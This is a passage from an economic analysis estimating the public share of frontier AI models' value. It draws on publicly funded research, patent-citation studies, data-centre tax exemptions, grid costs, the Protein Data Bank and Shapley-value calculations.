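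Laboratories pay most readily for text that nobody has written yet. For post-training they need worked examples from programmers, doctors and other specialists, which they can't collect by crawling the web. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by Zhu and Kang, compares the estimated 2024 revenue of the main companies that supply such data with the computing cost of the final training of six leading models. The revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost. One supplier, Scale AI, had revenue of about $870 million that year.

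The comparison probably exaggerates the importance of the data. The suppliers' revenue may include payments from customers who were not training these six models, while the computing figure leaves out experiments, failed runs and the cost of building data centres. Zhu and Kang also give two examples that assume a price of about $100 for each expert-made answer. The Chinese model MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 examples in reinforcement learning, which would have cost $14 million if people had written them all, compared with $500,000 for computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, used 600 examples, which would cost about $60,000 at that price, and $360 of computing.

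These are real replacement costs, because the buyer had no free alternative. If an expert's $100 answer runs to 500 words, it costs 20 cents a word. That is about 90 times Kandpal and Raffel's typing rate and a quarter of what *Britannica*'s publisher spent per word.

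## Tracing the contribution of publicly funded science

A developer can estimate the value of a body of text by training a model without it or by paying writers for a substitute. Neither approach works for a scientific idea, because nobody can rerun history without the research, and published findings have no price. Researchers have instead traced the contribution of publicly funded science through histories of particular projects, patent citations and economy-wide statistics. These methods show that public money mattered, but estimating its share of a model's value also requires estimating how much later the models would have arrived without it.

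### Histories of particular projects

In *The Innovation Engine*, the computer scientist David Patterson (2025) reviews 11 research projects he took part in at the University of California, Berkeley, between 1976 and 2016. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, sponsored the work, and companies gave smaller amounts. He counts five of the projects as major successes.

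One of the five led to the data centres in which companies now train frontier models. In the mid-1990s, one way to build a supercomputer was to put many processors in one machine with shared memory. Patterson's group proposed linking ordinary workstations through a fast network instead. In April 1997 their Network of Workstations became the first such cluster on the Top500 list of supercomputers, and ten years later clusters made up 80 per cent of the list. Two of Patterson's colleagues used the same design for a search engine, Inktomi, which became more popular than AltaVista, which ran on large shared-memory machines. Google and many other companies then built their services on clusters, and today's cloud data centres descend from those clusters.

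Another Berkeley laboratory was among the first to show that graphics chips, the kind Nvidia sells, suit machine learning. Its program ran about 100 times as fast as conventional software on ordinary processors.

Patterson estimates that all 11 projects cost the US government less than $100 million. He puts sales of products based substantially on their technology at well over $100 billion, and probably over $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, each dollar of research led to $10,000 of sales. He assumes that more than a tenth of sales goes to the federal government in tax, so the government's tax revenue would be at least a thousand times what it spent.

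Patterson's cost estimate includes the six projects that did not become major successes. The return is much less certain than the cost. It is a tenth as large on the lower sales figure, and sales also have to cover parts and wages. He based his tax rate partly on estimates from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The workers who made these products would also have paid tax in other jobs, so the government's gain is smaller than the tax on the sales.

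Public money also helped fund research on neural networks. When Geoffrey Hinton moved from the United States to Canada in 1987, most researchers doubted that they would work. He told CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, that he came "partly because CIFAR offered me a fellowship". Canadian governments, foundations and companies fund CIFAR. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, describes how CIFAR and a federal research council supported him when money for AI was scarce. In 2004 CIFAR started a programme on neural computation, which Hinton led for ten years. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun were early members, and the three later shared the Turing Award for deep learning. Sandusky was writing for CIFAR and does not say how much this support cost.

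The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded Andrew Barto, who shared a Turing Award with Richard Sutton for their work on reinforcement learning, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025). Laboratories now use reinforcement learning throughout post-training. The NSF also paid for research on language processing and was the main funder of LLVM, a free tool for turning program code into machine instructions, according to Communications of the ACM's *Special Issue* (2025) on federal funding. CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, relies on LLVM. DARPA funded early deep learning work at Stanford, as the recipient of the funding recalls in *The Unlikely Roots of Large Language Models*.

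Europe's contribution includes the usual method of splitting text into tokens. Rico Sennrich and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh, a public university, popularised it in a 2015 paper on machine translation. More generally, *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that patent applications later cited 40 per cent of the projects the European Research Council funded.

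There is an equally good case for crediting companies. *A PhD Student's Perspective on Research in NLP* (Ignat, Jin and Mihalcea, 2023) traces language models back to 1948, when Claude Shannon, then at Bell Labs, used statistics to model sequences of letters in English. Researchers at IBM applied similar models to speech in the 1970s and to translation in the 1980s. *A History of Large Language Models* (Gundersen, 2025) covers later ideas, including attention and pretraining, and includes Google's transformer among its landmarks.

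People carried ideas between universities and industry. Two inventors of the transformer studied engineering at the University of Southern California, and a third graduate helped lead the development of ChatGPT, according to USC Viterbi's *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT* (2023). USC is private but receives federal research grants, so it is unclear how much of their education taxpayers paid for.

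These histories can show which public projects contributed to AI, but not how much any of them mattered, because a historian can tell the same story by focusing on either the grants or the company laboratories.

### Patents and citations

Patents provide a more systematic record. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a university or company that invents something with US federal money may keep the patent but must disclose the funding in a government interest statement. Iori, Martinelli and Mina (2021), in *The direction of technical change in AI*, used these statements to study 114,670 AI patents that the US patent office granted between 1976 and 2019. Government agencies owned 929 of the patents, and the Navy, NASA and the Army held about two-thirds of those. Government interest statements appeared in 3,597 patents, and the Defense Department had supported 46 per cent of them. Some patents were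 in both groups, which together made up a little over 3 per cent of the sample.

To measure influence, Iori and colleagues followed chains of citations. Each patent cites earlier ones, so the whole set forms a network running from the oldest patents to the newest. A patent's score is the number of routes through the network that pass through it:

score = routes leading in × routes leading out

Suppose three routes lead from the oldest patents to an invention. If ten later patents cite it and no patent cites those ten, its score is 3 × 10 = 30. If only two later patents cite it but 50 routes lead on from each, its score is 3 × 100 = 300. A citation count would rank the first case higher. Iori and colleagues give a real example: two 1980s patents, from Bell Labs and IBM, on the statistical method that transformed speech recognition. Neither looks important by citation count, with fewer than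 200 citations in thirty years, but both lie on the main route to today's voice assistants.

The researchers then compared funded patents with other patents, adjusting for technology, number of inventors, number of legal claims and position in the network. Funded patents scored about 224 per cent higher. Agency-owned patents had a much larger advantage than patents that companies and universities obtained with federal money.

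The published coefficients imply that funded patents at the start of the network scored nearly seven times as high as others. The gap narrowed with each generation of inventions and disappeared after about 31 generations. Iori and colleagues conclude that government money had the most influence while the field was young, and that private research took over as commercial incentives grew.

Governments may also have backed the areas that were already the most promising. To allow for this, the researchers paired each funded patent with an unfunded one of similar technology and position, and the advantage remained. They also tried to isolate funding unrelated to a field's promise by using changes in defence patenting, which depend largely on geopolitics. Taken literally, the resulting estimate implies that funding multiplies a patent's score by more than 10¹⁷. This is implausibly large, so the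 estimate may support the direction of the effect but is not useful for judging its size.

Estimates of the effect of federal funding also depend on how influence is measured. When Iori and colleagues simply counted citations, federally funded AI patents received fewer than others. They argue that simple counts miss long-run influence, and the speech recognition example supports this. But a reader who prefers simple counts would conclude that federal funding made AI patents less influential.

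The 224 per cent also can't be converted into a share of AI's value. A route that runs through ten patents counts in full towards the score of each one, so the scores can't be added up and divided into shares. Multiplying the funded patents' 3 per cent by three therefore doesn't show that government funding accounts for about a tenth of the influence.

The sample also ends in 2019, two years after the transformer appeared and before chatbots became a large business. Much of it concerns speech recognition, image analysis and control systems. Patents miss work that researchers published without patenting, including academic papers and free software, and methods that companies kept secret. These gaps are serious for frontier models, because much of what the laboratories use was published as papers and open code.

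*Government-funded research increasingly fuels innovation* (Fleming, Greene and colleagues, 2019) counts a patent as relying on federal research if the government owned it, if it had a government interest statement, or if it directly cited a patent or scientific paper that acknowledged federal support. Across all technologies, not just AI, the share of US inventors' patents that met this test peaked at 30.0 per cent in 2011 and was 28.2 per cent in 2017. The share was 34.6 per cent among patents belonging to start-ups with venture capital, compared with 21.7 per cent among those belonging to companies in general.

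One citation is enough to pass this test, so a patent with one federally funded source among fifty counts the same as a patent whose sources were all federally funded. In 2017, on average, only 9.9 per cent of the earlier patents that a patent cited had federal support. The public share in the AI sample is just as sensitive to the definition. It is about 3 per cent if we count patents that received government money themselves, and 27.8 per cent if we count patents that cite a government-funded invention.

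Fleming and colleagues found that federal research leads to patents that others build on. Corporate patents that cited federally supported patents received 3.39 more citations over the next five years than similar corporate patents that did not. But they note that they have no estimate of what companies would have invented without the federal research. Some of those companies might have paid for the research themselves.

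### Returns across the whole economy

Economists can look for a counterfactual by studying unexpected rises and falls in public research. *The Public Origins of American Innovation* (Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) sorts US patents from 1950 to 2015 by funder and owner. About 97 per cent were privately funded and privately owned. Another 2 per cent were funded by the government but owned privately, for example by a university or company, and the government funded and owned the remaining 1 per cent.

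For each group, the researchers estimated how gross domestic product (GDP) and total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, changed in the ten years after an unexpected rise in patent filings. When the rise came from government-funded, privately owned patents and was large enough to increase total patenting by 1 per cent, both measures were about 0.2 per cent higher after eight or nine years. An equally large rise in purely private patents added no more than 0.1 per cent. Government-funded, privately owned patents made up only 2 per cent of patents but accounted for about 20 per cent of medium-term fluctuations in GDP and productivity.

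Summaries of this result often confuse fluctuations in growth with growth itself. London Business School's *Who really drives innovation?* (2026), for example, states that 2 per cent of patents account for around 20 per cent of productivity growth. To see how much the two can differ, suppose private research adds 1.8 percentage points to growth every year, while public research adds nothing in half of the years and 0.4 points in the rest. Growth would average 2 per cent a year, and public research would cause all of the fluctuation but only a tenth of the growth.

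In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised 2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens examined every major change in research budgets at five US federal agencies since the Second World War. They kept the changes that were largely unexpected and tracked productivity afterwards. Increases in non-defence research raised business productivity, with clear effects only after 8 to 15 years. They estimate that government research has produced at least one-fifth of the growth in business productivity since the war. Unlike the other estimate of about 20 per cent, this one measures a contribution to growth, and it comes from different data.

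Gazzani and colleagues also estimate that, over eight years, a dollar of government-funded innovation raised GDP by $8.86, compared with $4.72 for private innovation. The margins of error are wide and overlap, so the evidence that public funding had about twice the effect is only suggestive.

None of these figures directly measures the public share of AI's value. They average over vaccines, satellites and everything else that governments fund, and AI could be far from the average. Clancy raises the opposite concern in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, that results from one programme may not represent government research as a whole.

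The most obvious mismatch is in defence research. The Defense Department supported nearly half of the AI patents with government interest statements, but Fieldhouse and Mertens found inconclusive results for defence research. They suggest that secrecy may limit its benefits to others, or that the benefits may take more than 15 years to appear. Agency-owned patents had the most influence in AI, but Gazzani and colleagues found no significant average effect on the economy from patents that the government both funded and owned.

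### From influence to a share

Public funding plausibly brought neural networks and computing clusters forward by some number of years, k, though few people think they would never have existed without it. Treating the contribution as a speed-up makes it possible to calculate public funding's share of the value.

Suppose frontier models produce a constant value v every year from now on, and r is the rate at which people discount future value. The whole stream is worth v/r today. Without public funding, the same stream would start k years later and would be worth only e^(−rk) × v/r. The loss, as a fraction of the whole, is:

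share = (v/r − e^(−rk) × v/r) ÷ (v/r) = 1 − e^(−rk)

The annual value v cancels out, so the share depends only on the delay and the discount rate:

| Years brought forward (k) | Discount rate 2% | Discount rate 5% | Discount rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 10 | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 15 | 26% | 53% | 78% |

At a 5 per cent discount rate, the public share of the same models is 4.9 per cent if public funding saved one year and 53 per cent if it saved 15. Most disagreement about the value of public science to AI is therefore about k, the number of years saved.

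The estimate also depends on the assumption that the models' value stays constant. If their value instead grew by 3 per cent a year with the economy, and models that arrived late started at the higher level, a delay would remove only the early, less valuable years. At a 5 per cent discount rate, the share for a 15-year delay would then be 26 per cent instead of 53 per cent.

The result is a marginal contribution, so it can't be added directly to others. Private investment in chips may also have saved many years, and the two shares could total more than 100 per cent. Comparing the public share with the shares for text and capital requires a rule for dividing the total, such as the Shapley value.

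Delays from separate projects don't always add up. Suppose models would have arrived three years later without publicly funded clusters and five years later without publicly funded work on neural networks. If engineers could have solved both problems at the same time, losing both would delay models by five years. If one had to follow the other, the delay would be eight years. At 5 per cent, the combined share is 22 per cent in the first case and 33 per cent in the second.

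### What could show how many years

The best clue to k for a particular invention is how close other people were to it. Patterson's group's RAID project combined many small, cheap disks into one reliable storage system. By his account, when the group published its design, two companies already offered the simplest version, a third sold another, and IBM had filed a patent on a more advanced one. Companies would probably have reached the rest within a few years, so k for RAID is likely to be small.

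IBM had also explored simplified processors before Berkeley did, but its management delayed sharing the ideas. The Berkeley papers were public, and two engineers in Cambridge, England, drew on them to design the first ARM chip, which appeared in 1985. Nearly 300 billion ARM chips have shipped since. The public contribution was partly to publish ideas that IBM had held back. An estimate of k should therefore compare the dates when products would have reached users, not the dates when the idea first arose.

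The return can be large even if k is small. If Berkeley's projects brought their products forward by one year, the formula at 5 per cent reduces Patterson's $10,000 of sales per dollar to about $490. If they brought them forward by five years, the result is about $2,200. The true return would be lower, because sales overstate value.

Neural networks are a better candidate for a long delay, because public funders in Canada supported them when few others would. Bell Labs and IBM were making progress on speech with other statistical methods. However, neural networks also needed fast chips and huge amounts of text, which became available much later. If chips were the main obstacle, having the ideas ten years before the chips may have saved little time, because somebody could have rediscovered them once the hardware existed. On the other hand, training a generation of researchers takes years,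 and CIFAR's summer school alone has had more than 2,700 alumni. A laboratory starting without such people could have lost considerable time even with the right chips.

The gap between a grant and its effects does not measure k. The 8 to 15 years in Fieldhouse and Mertens is how long research took to affect productivity. A project could take 15 years to affect productivity and still bring a product forward by only one year, if a company would otherwise have done the same work a year later.

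Economists could get better evidence by comparing AI proposals that funding agencies ranked just above the funding cut-off with those just below it, and seeing how soon other groups produced the same results. They could also study sudden budget changes, but recent AI funding in the United States has been too steady for this. *Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023) reports 19,459 federal AI grants between 2017 and May 2023, with AI's share of all grants staying at about 8 to 9 per cent. The sharp cuts in earlier decades would be more informative, although the records are older and the field was much smaller.

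Current budgets are a poor guide to how much public funding contributed to frontier models. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts US non-defence spending on AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year and private AI investment at more than $109 billion in 2024. Dividing credit in proportion to these sums would give the public about 3 per cent. But most of the research that made frontier models possible took place decades earlier, when private spending was much smaller, and the private figure includes much besides research.

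An estimate also has to specify which governments' funding it assumes was absent. If the US government alone had not funded AI, Canadian and European researchers would still have made some of the discoveries, so the delay would have been shorter than if no government had funded it. The share credited to American taxpayers will therefore be smaller than the share credited to the public worldwide, and adding up national shares could miss the value of discoveries that any one of several countries would have made.

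Selection bias, which arises when people study only the cases that turned out well, affects all of this evidence. Dyevre (2024) notes that critics of public research often regard its success stories as cherry-picked. Gazzani and colleagues list government projects that failed, including a nuclear-powered aircraft and a reusable spaceplane, and warn that a few famous successes or failures can lead to opposite conclusions. Patterson includes his own weaker projects, but he won the Turing Award and is describing one of the most successful careers in computing. If a hundred research groups had each spent $100 million and only his had produced anything, their combined return would be $100 of sales per dollar instead of $10,000.

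Working backwards from a successful product creates another bias, because public funding is common in research. Among papers on large general-purpose AI models for which funding information was available, about 85 per cent had government funding and 29 per cent had corporate funding, according to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025). A historian who picked one of these papers would probably find government funding behind it, whether or not that funding made a difference. Company histories have the opposite bias, because they start from a product and focus on the employees who built it. To estimate k fairly, researchers would need to choose a set of inventions before looking at who funded them, then find out who else was working on each one and how far behind they were.

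## Pricing public infrastructure and public datasets

Much public infrastructure has a price, though publicly funded science rarely does. A state can charge an AI company sales tax or waive it, and a utility can sell the company power at cost or for less. In both cases, an analyst can calculate the difference in dollars.

An estimate of the public contribution to frontier AI should exclude general infrastructure, such as the internet, roads and courts, which is open to everyone on the same terms. This infrastructure can be very valuable. *Funding the future* (Haddad, 2026) cites an estimate that the US government's GPS has produced $1.4 trillion in benefits for American companies since the 1980s. Frontier models could not exist without the internet, so its marginal contribution is their entire value, but the same is true of online banks. AI companies and online banks both pay for the internet's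 public origins through ordinary taxes. An AI laboratory that makes a loss pays little tax on profits, but so does any other loss-making company. A claim based on general infrastructure would therefore apply to business as a whole.

Data-centre tax exemptions, grid upgrades that other customers pay for, public supercomputer time and chip subsidies are more specific forms of support. For each, an analyst can estimate how much the company saved by comparing the price it paid with the cost. The support favoured particular firms if the offer wasn't open to everyone, and it changed nothing if the company would have built without it.

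### The subsidy equivalent

The saving is called the subsidy equivalent:

subsidy equivalent = (market price − price paid) × quantity

For a tax exemption, the "market price" is the tax that other buyers pay. If a hypothetical company buys $30 billion of equipment for a one-gigawatt data centre in a state with a 6 per cent sales tax, an exemption saves it $1.8 billion at the time of purchase, or $360 million a year spread over a five-year equipment life. Running at full power all year, the site uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours (1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours). Buying that power for $5 per megawatt-hour below cost saves about $44 million a year, roughly an eighth of the annual tax saving.

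This is the company's gain, which can differ from the public's loss. If the company would otherwise have built in another state, the state that waived the tax would not have collected it anyway.

### Tax exemptions

Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, nearly matches the invented case. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) puts exempt purchases at $33.2 billion and the tax saving at $1.94 billion in fiscal year 2025. The companies reported these figures, and the state did not independently check them.

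*Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a study for Georgia's state auditors, estimated that one exemption programme cost the state $474 million in tax in the same year. The extra construction and operations it attracted brought in about $42 million, or 9 cents for each dollar waived.

Costs have far exceeded forecasts, partly because the exemptions usually have no cap and grow with whatever companies buy.

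| State and year | Forecast | Later figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, fiscal 2025 | about $100 million | $1.6 billion | 16 |
| Ohio, 2025 | $136 million | $1.6 billion | 12 |
| Texas, fiscal 2025 | $130 million | over $1 billion | 8 |
| Georgia, fiscal 2026 | $327 million | $2.5 billion | 8 |

The Virginia row comes from Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks* and leaves out local tax. Signal Ohio reported the Ohio figures, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026) gives the other two. Georgia's later figure is a forecast that covers two programmes and local tax, so it is not comparable with the $474 million. Ohio's governor paused new exemptions in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Fourteen states do not disclose what their exemptions cost, according to States Newsroom's *Many states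 don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026).

Few buyers qualify for the exemptions. Georgia requires a minimum investment of $25 million to $250 million, depending on the county's population, so a small business that buys one server pays the tax. In Indiana, Amazon received more than 83 per cent of the subsidy in 2025, according to a press release by the watchdog Good Jobs First in AutoInformed's *Data Center Tax Abatements Threaten State Budgets and You*.

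The hardest question is what share of data centres would have come without the exemption. Virginia assumes 10 per cent, based on a 2019 study by its legislature's audit commission. A 2022 evaluation in Georgia used the same figure because it had almost no data of its own. Justice and Shepherd replaced it with 70 per cent, using records from 34 data centres that had used or applied for the exemption and national data on where companies build.

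The choice reverses the result for Virginia. The state expects investments from fiscal 2024 and 2025 to produce $5.35 billion in state and local tax over five years, against $3.23 billion waived, for a net gain of $2.11 billion. Without the exemption, a share s of the investment would still have come and paid all its taxes:

revenue without the exemption = s × ($5.35 billion + $3.23 billion)

With s at 10 per cent, this is $0.86 billion, so the exemption leaves Virginia $1.25 billion better off. With s at Georgia's 70 per cent, it is $6.0 billion, and the exemption leaves Virginia $3.9 billion worse off. The exemption breaks even when s is about 25 per cent. Georgia's estimate may not apply to Virginia, and a more recent analysis by Virginia's audit commission put the share that would have come anyway as low as zero. But findings on business incentives in general are closer to Georgia's figure.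 A 2018 study by the Upjohn Institute, an employment research centre, estimated that 75 to 98 per cent of subsidised companies would have made the same choice without the money, according to a separate article in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

Both states ask whether a data centre would have come to their state, but for the value of AI models it matters only whether the company would have built it somewhere. At least 37 states offer incentives, so a company that Georgia turned away could build in Ohio and train the same model. Even if every state ended its exemption at once, equipment would cost about 6 per cent more, which is unlikely to stop companies that are competing for scarce chips. The exemptions therefore transfer a lot of money from taxpayers but probably contribute little to what the models can do. They also cover data centres used for storage and ordinary cloud computing,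 so only part of the money relates to AI.

### Who pays for the grid

PJM, which runs the electricity grid across all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, holds auctions in which power plants sell a promise to be available. Every plant gets the same price, so a small increase in demand can be expensive for all customers. Suppose existing customers need 100 units at a price of 10, costing them 1,000. Data centres then raise demand to 105, which requires a more expensive plant and doubles the price to 20. Existing customers now pay 2,000, and the data centres pay 100.

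According to the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent monitor, wholesale power cost $116.53 per megawatt-hour from January to July 2026 and would have cost $106.05 without data centres' effect on PJM's capacity auctions. The difference of $10.48 comes to about $5.1 billion across the 487 million megawatt-hours that customers used in those seven months. This estimate leaves out any effect on energy prices and transmission charges, as Utility Dive (2026) notes. Utility Dive also reported that, of the $6.5 billion the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion was for data centres that companies had not yet built.

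The $5.1 billion is a real cost to customers, but it isn't a subsidy to AI companies, because data centres pay the higher price too and the extra money goes to the owners of power plants. Adding it to the tax exemptions would count a saving that AI companies never received.

Connection costs are a better fit. A report by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that utilities in PJM had passed on to ordinary customers more than $4.3 billion of the cost of connecting data centres. Data centres paid for their own connections in only 5 per cent of projects, according to Energy Central's *The real cost of connecting data centers to the grid*, which describes the report. Data Center Frontier's *Study Finds $4B in Data Center Grid Costs Shifted to Consumers* explains that the rules spread the cost of high-voltage lines over everyone because such lines used to serve the whole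 region. The rules predate single customers that need more than 100 megawatts. Data centres also pay general transmission charges, so they cover some of the $4.3 billion themselves.

Studies disagree about whether data centres raise or lower retail electricity rates. *Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found that the arrival of data centres between 2010 and 2024 raised average retail rates by 2.7 per cent and household rates by 2.1 per cent. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) found that a 10 per cent increase in a state's data-centre capacity lowered household rates by about 0.4 per cent between 2015 and 2024. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a report by the consultancy E3, found no evidence in existing studies that other customers had subsidised data centres.

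A data centre can lower or raise the average price of electricity. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, for an average of $100 each. A data centre then buys another 2 million a year. If the grid has room, the same $1 billion is spread over 12 million and the average falls to $83. If the utility has to spend another $400 million a year on plants and lines, the average rises to $117. Meeks and colleagues found smaller price increases where utilities made better use of existing equipment. Both studies of retail rates end in 2024, before most of the costs that PJM's monitor measured, so they provide little evidence about a grid that is short of capacity.

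If the data centre in the example paid the extra $400 million itself, everyone else would still pay $100. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* describes new "beneficiary-pays" tariffs designed to achieve this. According to Congress.wiki's *Expressing the sense of Congress that the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), large cloud and AI companies signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March 2026, agreeing to accept separate rates and to pay for capacity whether or not they use it. If they keep the pledge, the subsidy equivalent for new sites should be close to zero.

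### Public computing and chips

Governments also provide or subsidise computing power. The European Union's AI Factories give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers, and Japan has subsidised the expansion of computing for AI. Beijing's city government gives firms 100 million yuan (roughly $14 million) a year in computing subsidies, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every seven hours in the first half of 2026. These programmes can help a university or a start-up a great deal, but the leading laboratories run on private hardware and would have built their models without them.

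Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) argue in *European Public AI* that public AI infrastructure should be available to all on equal terms. They warn that the EU's Apply AI plan, worth more than €1 billion, could end up mainly subsidising private firms. A company that receives a subsidy may also not keep the benefit. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses a subsidy for businesses that use a model, and points out that the model's developer can respond by raising its fee.

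Similar reasoning applies to chips, which owe a lot to public money. Haddad notes that the US government was the main early buyer of transistors and integrated circuits, and its orders pushed manufacturers to make them cheaper and more reliable. But a laboratory today pays the market price for its chips, so its subsidy equivalent is zero. How much public research saves the laboratory depends on whether suppliers pass on their lower costs. Suppose a chip costs $15,000 to make, laboratories will pay up to $40,000, and a single supplier cannot meet all its orders. If public research cuts the manufacturing cost to $10,000, the supplier can still charge $40,000, and its margin grows by $5,000. If several equal suppliers competed, they would pass most of the saving to laboratories, which would then pass it to their customers.

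Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 per cent suggests that the chip market in late 2026 was closer to having a single supplier. Laboratories have still gained from decades of faster chips, but much of the current return on public chip research goes to chipmakers as rent. An analyst who adds this research to the laboratories' other inputs will count it twice, because the price of the chips already includes it. Grants to chip factories, including those the US government converted into a stake in Intel, benefit laboratories only if they lower the price of chips.

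### The Protein Data Bank

The clearest example of a public dataset behind an AI system is the Protein Data Bank, an open archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, determined by experiment. Haddad describes it as a government-backed effort that began in 1971 and took more than 50 years to reach about 200,000 structures. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaFold model on the archive, and the model then helped produce more than 200 million predicted structures in about a year.

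DeepMind paid nothing for the Protein Data Bank, but the archive is free to everyone, so this was not a favour to one company. The subsidy equivalent cannot be calculated because the archive has no market price, so an analyst has to use replacement cost instead. If each of its roughly 200,000 structures cost $100,000 to determine, an invented figure, replacing the archive would cost $20 billion. As with text, this is only an upper limit, since a company would be unlikely to fund 50 years of experiments to train a model. Biologists had also used the archive for decades before AlphaFold, so AI should not bear the whole cost.

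AlphaFold multiplied the number of available structures by a thousand, but it did not increase their total value by as much. At the same price per structure, its predictions would be worth $20 trillion, which nobody would have paid. Researchers also still need experiments to check the most important predictions.

The Shapley value is one way to divide the gain. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the archive is worth 20 without the model, the model is worth nothing without the archive, and together they are worth 100. If the archive comes first, it adds 20 and the model adds 80. If the model comes first, it adds nothing and the archive adds 100. Averaging over the two orders gives 60 to the archive and 40 to the model. This division is a little too simple, because AlphaFold also used public databases of protein sequences.

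This calculation is possible because the Protein Data Bank has clear boundaries, the model has one main task, and scientists can compare its predictions with measured structures. Frontier language models have none of these advantages. Their sources overlap, people use them for many tasks, from coding to answering medical questions, and much of their skill comes from post-training. Their closest equivalent to the Protein Data Bank is the open web as a whole, and no laboratory has tried to train a frontier model without it.

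## Putting an estimate together and checking one

Any estimate of the public share depends on assumptions about what companies could have made without the public inputs. An analyst can express those assumptions as two numbers and then calculate the share.

Suppose a company's models are worth 100. Without publicly funded science, a fraction a of that value would remain. Without free public data, a fraction b would remain. Without either, a fraction ab would remain, assuming that losing one input does the same proportional damage whether or not the other is there. Without the company, the public inputs would produce none of this value.

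Under the Shapley rule, the data add nothing in the half of the six orders of arrival in which they come before the company. In a sixth they come straight after the company and ahead of the science, raising the value from 100ab to 100a. In a third they come last and raise it from 100b to 100. The average, and the matching one for science, are:

data = 100 × (1 − b) × (a/6 + 1/3)

science = 100 × (1 − a) × (b/6 + 1/3)

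If public funding brought the models forward by five years and the discount rate is 5 per cent, the years-brought-forward formula gives a = e^(−0.25), or 0.779. There is no such formula for b, so the analyst has to choose a figure, here 0.6. The share for public data is then 100 × 0.4 × (0.130 + 0.333) = 18.5 per cent, and the share for public science is 100 × 0.221 × (0.100 + 0.333) = 9.6 per cent. The total public share is 28.1 per cent.

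| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years science was brought forward | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| a, at a 5% discount rate | 0.905 | 0.779 | 0.472 |
| b | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Data | 4.8 | 18.5 | 33.0 |
| Science | 4.6 | 9.6 | 19.3 |
| **Public share** | **9.4** | **28.1** | **52.3** |
| Company | 90.6 | 71.9 | 47.7 |

A b of 0.9 means the company could cheaply buy text nearly as good as the free kind, while a b of 0.2 means it could find no adequate substitute at a price worth paying. Even if a and b were both zero, the public share would be only two-thirds, because the company, as one of three indispensable players, would still get a third.

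### Adding the infrastructure

Tax exemptions and cheap power probably change little about what the models can do, so they should not be players in this game. Taxpayers still paid for them, so the analyst should add them at the end as a sum of money.

Suppose the value to divide is $20 billion a year of rent, and the company runs the invented one-gigawatt site that saved $360 million a year in sales tax and $44 million in power costs. The $404 million is already inside the $20 billion, because lower costs mean higher rent. The analyst should therefore take it out before applying the percentage and then add it back in full:

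($20 billion − $0.404 billion) × 28.1% + $0.404 billion = $5.9 billion a year

The low case gives $2.3 billion and the high case $10.7 billion. Infrastructure is about a sixth of the total in the low case and under a twentieth in the high one.

### Which assumption matters most

The high figure is more than five times the low one, and the whole difference comes from a and b. In the middle case, moving b from 0.9 to 0.2 raises the public share from 15 to 45 per cent, and moving the years from 2 to 15 raises it from 23 to 39 per cent. The other choices matter less. Discount rates of 2 and 10 per cent give middle-case shares of 23 and 34 per cent. If the losses added up, so that 38 remained without both inputs instead of 47, the share would be 31 per cent. If the science were useless without the data, 60 would remain and the share would be 24 per cent.

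Some evidence on a comes from a survey by the economist Edwin Mansfield, published in *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991). He asked research executives at 76 large American firms about the products they had launched between 1975 and 1985. They said that without recent academic research, about 11 per cent of the products would have been delayed by a year or more, or not developed at all. The figure for information processing was also 11 per cent. The firms thought these products would have taken at least nine years longer on average without the research. AcaWiki's *Academic research and industrial innovation*, a summary of his follow-up study, gives a similar share for 1986 to 1994.

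A nine-year delay gives a = 0.64. For the average product in the survey, the loss would be only about 4 per cent, because most of the products needed no recent academic research. Frontier models look more like the minority that did need it, since neural networks and computing clusters both owe a lot to university laboratories. But the nine-year figure comes from executives' opinions about other products half a century ago. Mansfield also counted only research from the 15 years before a launch, which would leave out much of the early work on neural networks.

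Economy-wide figures suggest a somewhat shorter delay. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that government research accounts for at least a fifth of business productivity growth. If it also accounted for a fifth of the value of frontier models, *a* would be 0.8, equivalent to a delay of about four and a half years. With *a* between 0.64 and 0.8, the middle case falls between 27 and 33 per cent, a much narrower range than 23 to 39.

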